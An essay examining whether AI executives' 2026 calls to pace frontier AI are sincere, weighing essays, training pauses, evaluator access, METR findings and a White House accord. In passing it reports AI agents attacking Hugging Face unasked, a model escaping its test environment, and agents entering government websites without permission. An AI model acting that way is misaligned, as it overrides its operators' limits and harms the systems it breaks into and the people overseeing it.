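A bad answer weakens the evidence but doesn't show that the speaker is lying. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did will do badly on the second question even if it is sincere, and people often profit from saying things they believe.

### September 12, hour by hour

Earlier that week, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had made news by resigning from Anthropic with a dire warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced models. Berkowitz gives the sequence that Saturday, in Eastern time:

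- **10 a.m.:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 3,800 words.
- **About 11 a.m.:** Musk quotes it and writes, "Dario is right."
- **12:30 p.m.:** Altman writes, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- **7 p.m.:** Hassabis writes that the essay's direction is correct, but that the details need working through.

Amodei gave two reasons for writing. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about controlling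 dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News, he thought the most feasible international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the hardest would be a speed limit on self-improving AI.

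Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific. In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The decision could be expensive, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. In an August news report in Chinese, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Liu Xiaojie (2026) wrote that investors were disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion.

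### Hidden preferences, new incidents or politics?

All four leaders had expressed some support for slowing down before they made their endorsements, so they had not been hiding a preference for caution. The timing, four endorsements in nine hours, still looks like a cascade. Amodei and Hassabis had said in January that they would prefer a slower pace, and Altman had supported the option of slowing down in June. Musk fits the theory of hidden preferences better, since he had pointedly stayed out of the earlier calls that year, but he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. If a cascade did take place, it probably changed how urgently the leaders were willing to speak more than it revealed what they thought.

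New incidents explain OpenAI's behavior better. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its test environment. The report came out more than three weeks before Amodei's essay. Incidents can also lead executives to reveal preferences they already held, because someone who has worried for years risks less by saying so once everyone has seen something go wrong.

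The political explanation also fits the timing. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. But President Trump was pushing back against a slowdown, so the endorsements risked annoying the administration even if they pleased Congress.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would strengthen it |
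|---|---|---|
| Hidden preferences came out | Four leaders spoke within nine hours, and Musk had stayed out of earlier calls | Private messages from before July in which leaders wanted a slower pace but were afraid to say so |
| Incidents changed minds | Amodei cites the July attack, and OpenAI paused training in August | Research plans that changed soon after an incident, and changed most at the companies with the worst ones |
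| Leaders were positioning themselves | Elections were close and Congress was threatening to act | Lobbying against the specific rules that would slow the speaker's own company |

The companies hold much of this evidence, and they may have to hand over some of it if the antitrust lawsuit that four subscribers filed on September 18 gets far enough.

Leaders' behavior after the election is a weaker test of their sincerity than it seems. Amodei published a second essay on November 30, which we would not expect if leaders had only wanted to influence voters on November 3. But by then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress and calls for restrictions on AI were growing, so leaders had as much reason as before to look cautious.

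### Does regulatory capture explain it?

Critics suspected that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competition. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating technological and economic power with Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives the classic example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and, under their influence, never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

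Alex Tabarrok, the economist who proposed paying signers when a pledge fails, doubted that the standard model of regulatory capture fits the AI companies. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agrees with him that it doesn't apply. One difference is that the airlines took over an existing regulator, while AI companies were asking for limits on pace that no regulator yet enforced. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, also rejects the word "capture", but only because he thinks big business came up with these rules and so doesn't need to capture them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

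Cowen's own explanation is that Amodei, Altman and Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI, and each sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won. He concludes that we should believe them when they claim to be altruistic, even though winning would also serve their selfish interests.

If Cowen is right, asking whether the leaders are sincere isn't enough, because someone can sincerely want a slower race and also want his rivals to do most of the slowing. Whether a leader accepts terms that hurt his own position is more useful evidence. For example, Anthropic would reveal more by endorsing a ceiling on capability, which would let rivals catch up, than by endorsing a cap on the rate of improvement, which would protect its lead.

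In his first essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, calling for it is only weak evidence of real caution, because Anthropic would lose little even if everyone agreed.

A company that accepts David Sacks's dare to slow down without waiting for the government, and makes a real sacrifice to do so, gives good evidence that it wants to slow down, though refusing wouldn't prove that a company was insincere. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, likewise urges AI leaders to look for solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians. By the end of November, both companies had slowed down somewhat on their own.

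### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept the one promise it had made unilaterally, which was to give outside evaluators access to the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the access was meant to be permanent and that evaluators were to have offices, badges and company laptops. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow development, but it makes a company's other promises easier to check and reduces its control over what the public learns. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's own reports on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

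On November 5, the evaluation group METR reported what its staff had found while working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they interviewed employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

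METR measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup.

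Headlines set this finding against Amodei's call to slow down, but it reveals almost nothing about whether Anthropic slowed down afterward. Only 47 days of the year up to October 29 came after his essay. Suppose Anthropic had been improving at twice its old rate until September 12, then immediately halved its pace. Its average for the year would still be

(318 × 2 + 47 × 1) / 365 ≈ 1.87

times the old rate, which METR couldn't have distinguished from 2. The finding does help to pin down what slowing means. A company that drops from 2 times its old rate to 1.5 has slowed down, although it is still moving faster than it did the year before. Anyone who asks for a slower pace should therefore say slower than what.

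METR's access had limits too. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible for a company worried about a race, but it would also be convenient if the company had something to hide. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know when they are taking a finding on trust.

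Evaluators can also disagree with a company about whether it has reached its own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

By late November, no industry-wide slowdown was visible. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models were still improving quickly at skills useful for AI research. However, companies make many of the decisions behind a model months before they release it, so a slowdown that began in September might not show up until 2027.

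### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI slowed down more than once. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Some of this training had resumed by August 19, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Liu reports that OpenAI also used a lot of computing power for monitoring, about 20% as much as the activity it monitored.

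In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by entering government websites without permission. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but gave no date. On September 28 it confirmed that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

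These pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI wants a slower pace in general, even though they applied whatever its rivals did and took time it could have used to compete. A company that wanted maximum speed would also stop training if its agents kept breaking into other people's computers, since another incident could bring lawsuits or a government order. It would also avoid selling a model that went beyond its users' instructions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers didn't wait long for a replacement.

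Outsiders also can't easily tell a safety pause from an ordinary setback. Liu describes online critics who wondered whether AI companies would start blaming safety whenever a training run went badly. OpenAI could answer them by letting evaluators see how the run was going just before each pause. If the model was performing well and OpenAI stopped anyway, it gave up more by pausing, which makes its stated caution more convincing.

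### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, the day after OpenAI confirmed it was holding back its model, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the accord's name does not imply limits on the most powerful AI. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

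None of those obligations limits how fast a company may improve its models. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators, then proposed a speed limit that Congress still had to enact. A company could hire its auditors on time, meet every standard for internal controls and still double its pace. The auditors could be useful later if the companies agree to slow down and need someone to check that they have.

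### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports two steps that Amodei announced on November 30. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

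The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the decision, which makes it more informative than OpenAI's pauses. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

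Lifland (2026) is less impressed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each successive model.

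| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with a lot of uncertainty. The second row is what Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer, so Anthropic adopted between a sixth and a quarter of that on its own. We would expect this gap if the company wants to slow down but is afraid of falling behind, or if it has worked out how little it can do and still get credit.

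Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case it gave up nothing by delaying. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause. A third noted that a six-week delay would end around the time the new Congress arrived. Anthropic could settle the first reader's question by letting METR publish when the company had originally scheduled the run and how it used the computing power instead. The delay was a sacrifice if the chips went to customers or to safety research, but it might not have slowed Anthropic at all if they went to making existing models better at AI research.

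### Scoring the acts

| Act | Cost | Binds without others? | Can outsiders check? | Other gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The September 12 calls to slow down | Low | No | Little to check | Goodwill before elections and new laws |
| OpenAI postpones its share sale | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but not the reason | More time to improve its finances |
| Anthropic admits evaluators | Medium: less secrecy, but no less speed | Yes | Partly, because of redactions | Trust from regulators and customers |
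| OpenAI pauses training | Medium | Yes | Hardly | Fewer incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Low to medium | Yes | Yes, but not the reason | Avoids selling a model that misbehaves |
| White House accord | Low, and none of it in speed | Voluntary, with no limit on pace | Partly, through auditors | Goodwill from the administration |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Low to medium | Yes | Only if evaluators may report on it | Reputation, and better security |
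| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Medium if it lasts | Yes, but as an experiment | Only if evaluators may report on it | A precedent for the law it wants |

The 14-day wait is probably the best evidence of a preference for a slower pace, because it directly slows the use of AI to build AI and no accident forced it on Anthropic. But Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier and can end the experiment whenever it likes. A company that prefers speed but wants to look careful could have taken any of these actions. Both companies say they would prefer a larger slowdown if their rivals joined, and these actions don't show otherwise. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI are even harder to judge, because the clearest sign of caution from either that autumn was a short post by its leader.

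### A dare that a conditional company could accept

A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did can back that claim with money, without slowing down alone. It could deposit money with a government or a court and agree to forfeit it if the named rivals verifiably slow down and the company doesn't. A company that means what it says expects to get its money back whatever its rivals do. If the deposit is $5 billion and there is a 20% chance that the rivals slow down, a company that plans to race anyway should expect to lose $1 billion.

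The deposit would also make the promise easier to keep. If it were large enough, the threat of losing it would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as the penalty on a lone racer does.

The deposit shows real caution only if rivals have a real chance of slowing down. If everyone is sure they won't, an insincere company can safely make the deposit and be praised for it. The offer would also need government supervision, because the deposit might otherwise look like an invitation to collude under antitrust law.

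### When people profess more caution than they feel

Most methods for revealing preferences are designed for people who hide their caution, but since September some people may have begun to exaggerate it. For example, an engineer whose chief executive has published two essays on pacing may find it awkward to say that she likes the current speed.

Anthropic's hiring may encourage this too. Amodei writes that when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This spreads good habits, but the request comes from the candidate's future boss, and Mowshowitz has warned that some candidates praise safety to fit in. Suppose 100 people turn down a rival to join Anthropic, 30 for its safety practices and 70 for the pay or the work. If half of the 70 also cite safety, the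 rival hears that reason from 65 people and concludes that caution matters to recruits about twice as much as it does.

Lotz mentions earlier Axios reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea. Someone who expects a safe handover may see little reason to slow down, and may prefer not to say so to colleagues who disagree.

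Researchers can look for exaggeration with the same methods they use to look for fear. If 80% of a company's staff favor pacing when they give their names but only 55% do anonymously, people are overstating their caution. Staff may overstate their caution at Anthropic and hide it at a company whose leaders talk mainly about speed. A survey that pooled the two companies could find no gap, because the errors would cancel out.

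Exaggeration can also do practical damage. Organizers who believe the 80% figure might set a pledge's threshold at 60% of staff, and the pledge could then fail even though more than half of the company wanted it to succeed.
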